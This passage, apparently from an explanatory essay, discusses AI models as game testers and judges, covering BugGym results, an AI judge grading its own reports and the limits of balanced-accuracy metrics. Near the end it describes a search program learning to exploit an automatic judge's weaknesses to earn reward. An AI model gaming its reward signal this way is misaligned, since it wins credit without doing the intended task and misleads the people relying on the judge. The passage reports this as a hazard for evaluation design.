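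TITAN found a quest that asked players to defeat six enemies but sometimes ended after five. It could detect this mistake in the game's logic because the instructions gave the right number. An exploit often breaks no instruction. It also tends to help a player progress, so an oracle that checks for stuck players won't catch it. The time oracle could in principle report a task that finishes too quickly, but the paper's examples are all of things that take too long.

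Tests from 2026 use stronger models. In April, Jiang and colleagues reported that the best model they tried, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of 124 bugs in 30 small games. In November, Maniar and Banatt reported better results on BugGym, a set of quests with 48 planted bugs. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31. None of Astra's 67 reports turned out to be false, though one remained undecided. Six of Argon's 56 reports were false.

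BugGym comes closer to testing a model's sense of intent because 11 of its planted bugs are "design concerns" rather than malfunctions. These include misleading directions, quest logs that give away a surprise, and quests that take far too long. For example, an enemy might drop a necessary item 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, so that a player needs 200 fights on average instead of two. But none of the seven types that Maniar and Banatt describe specifically concerns winning too easily.

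A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the reports. It could read the game's source code, a full record of play and the list of planted bugs. When a report described a planted bug, the judge only had to check whether it matched the list and the evidence supported it. For any other report, it had to decide whether the behaviour was unintended, which is much closer to the problem a studio faces. It credited Astra with discovering 11 unintended behaviours that were not on the list.

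However, source code only partly reveals the designers' intent. A judge who read only the code of Rise of Atlantis would have found that the minimum price worked as written. To object to the grain strategy, the judge would also have to know what the designers wanted the market to do.

Sol also played the quests, so it judged its own reports. Luo and colleagues warn that language models may prefer their own outputs. There is no obvious sign of this in BugGym, where Sol accepted 95.9 per cent of its own reports and 98.5 per cent of Astra's, but a different judge would have been a useful check.

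Developers should probably use an exact check when they can write one. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 100 AI-built games in which people had labelled whether particular behaviours worked. Executable checks (small programs that inspect the game directly) had a balanced accuracy of 92.59 per cent, compared with 78.41 per cent for a model that used video.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on good examples and its accuracy on bad ones. This matters because exploits are rare. If 5 per cent of recorded attacks use an exploit, a judge that approves every attack is right 95 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent.

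Models seem better suited to judging presentation. In the same study, their scores for how the games looked agreed fairly closely with human ratings (a correlation of 0.829), but an attack that looks good may still be unfair.

To avoid false alarms, the glitch detector in the flying-boat study compares each suspected glitch with plausible in-game explanations. This should stop it from flagging strange but valid events. It could also make exploits harder to spot, since many of them, like the FIFA 99 corner kick, have a normal explanation.

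If an automatic judge guides the search, the program may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as programs did in research cited by Luo and colleagues. Suppose a hockey program earned a reward whenever a language model labeled its goal unfair. It might learn to skate in odd circles before an ordinary shot, because the model was more likely to label such goals unfair. A person or an independent judge would have to check the results.

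A more direct test would use strategies that designers have already decided whether to allow. For example, a model could read the rules and aims of Rise of Atlantis, then predict that the team would remove the grain strategy and keep over-hiring. The examples would have to come from unpublished games or recent decisions, so that the model couldn't remember the answers. Studios could take the removed exploits from their update notes, but they would also need a record of the surprising tactics that their designers chose to keep.
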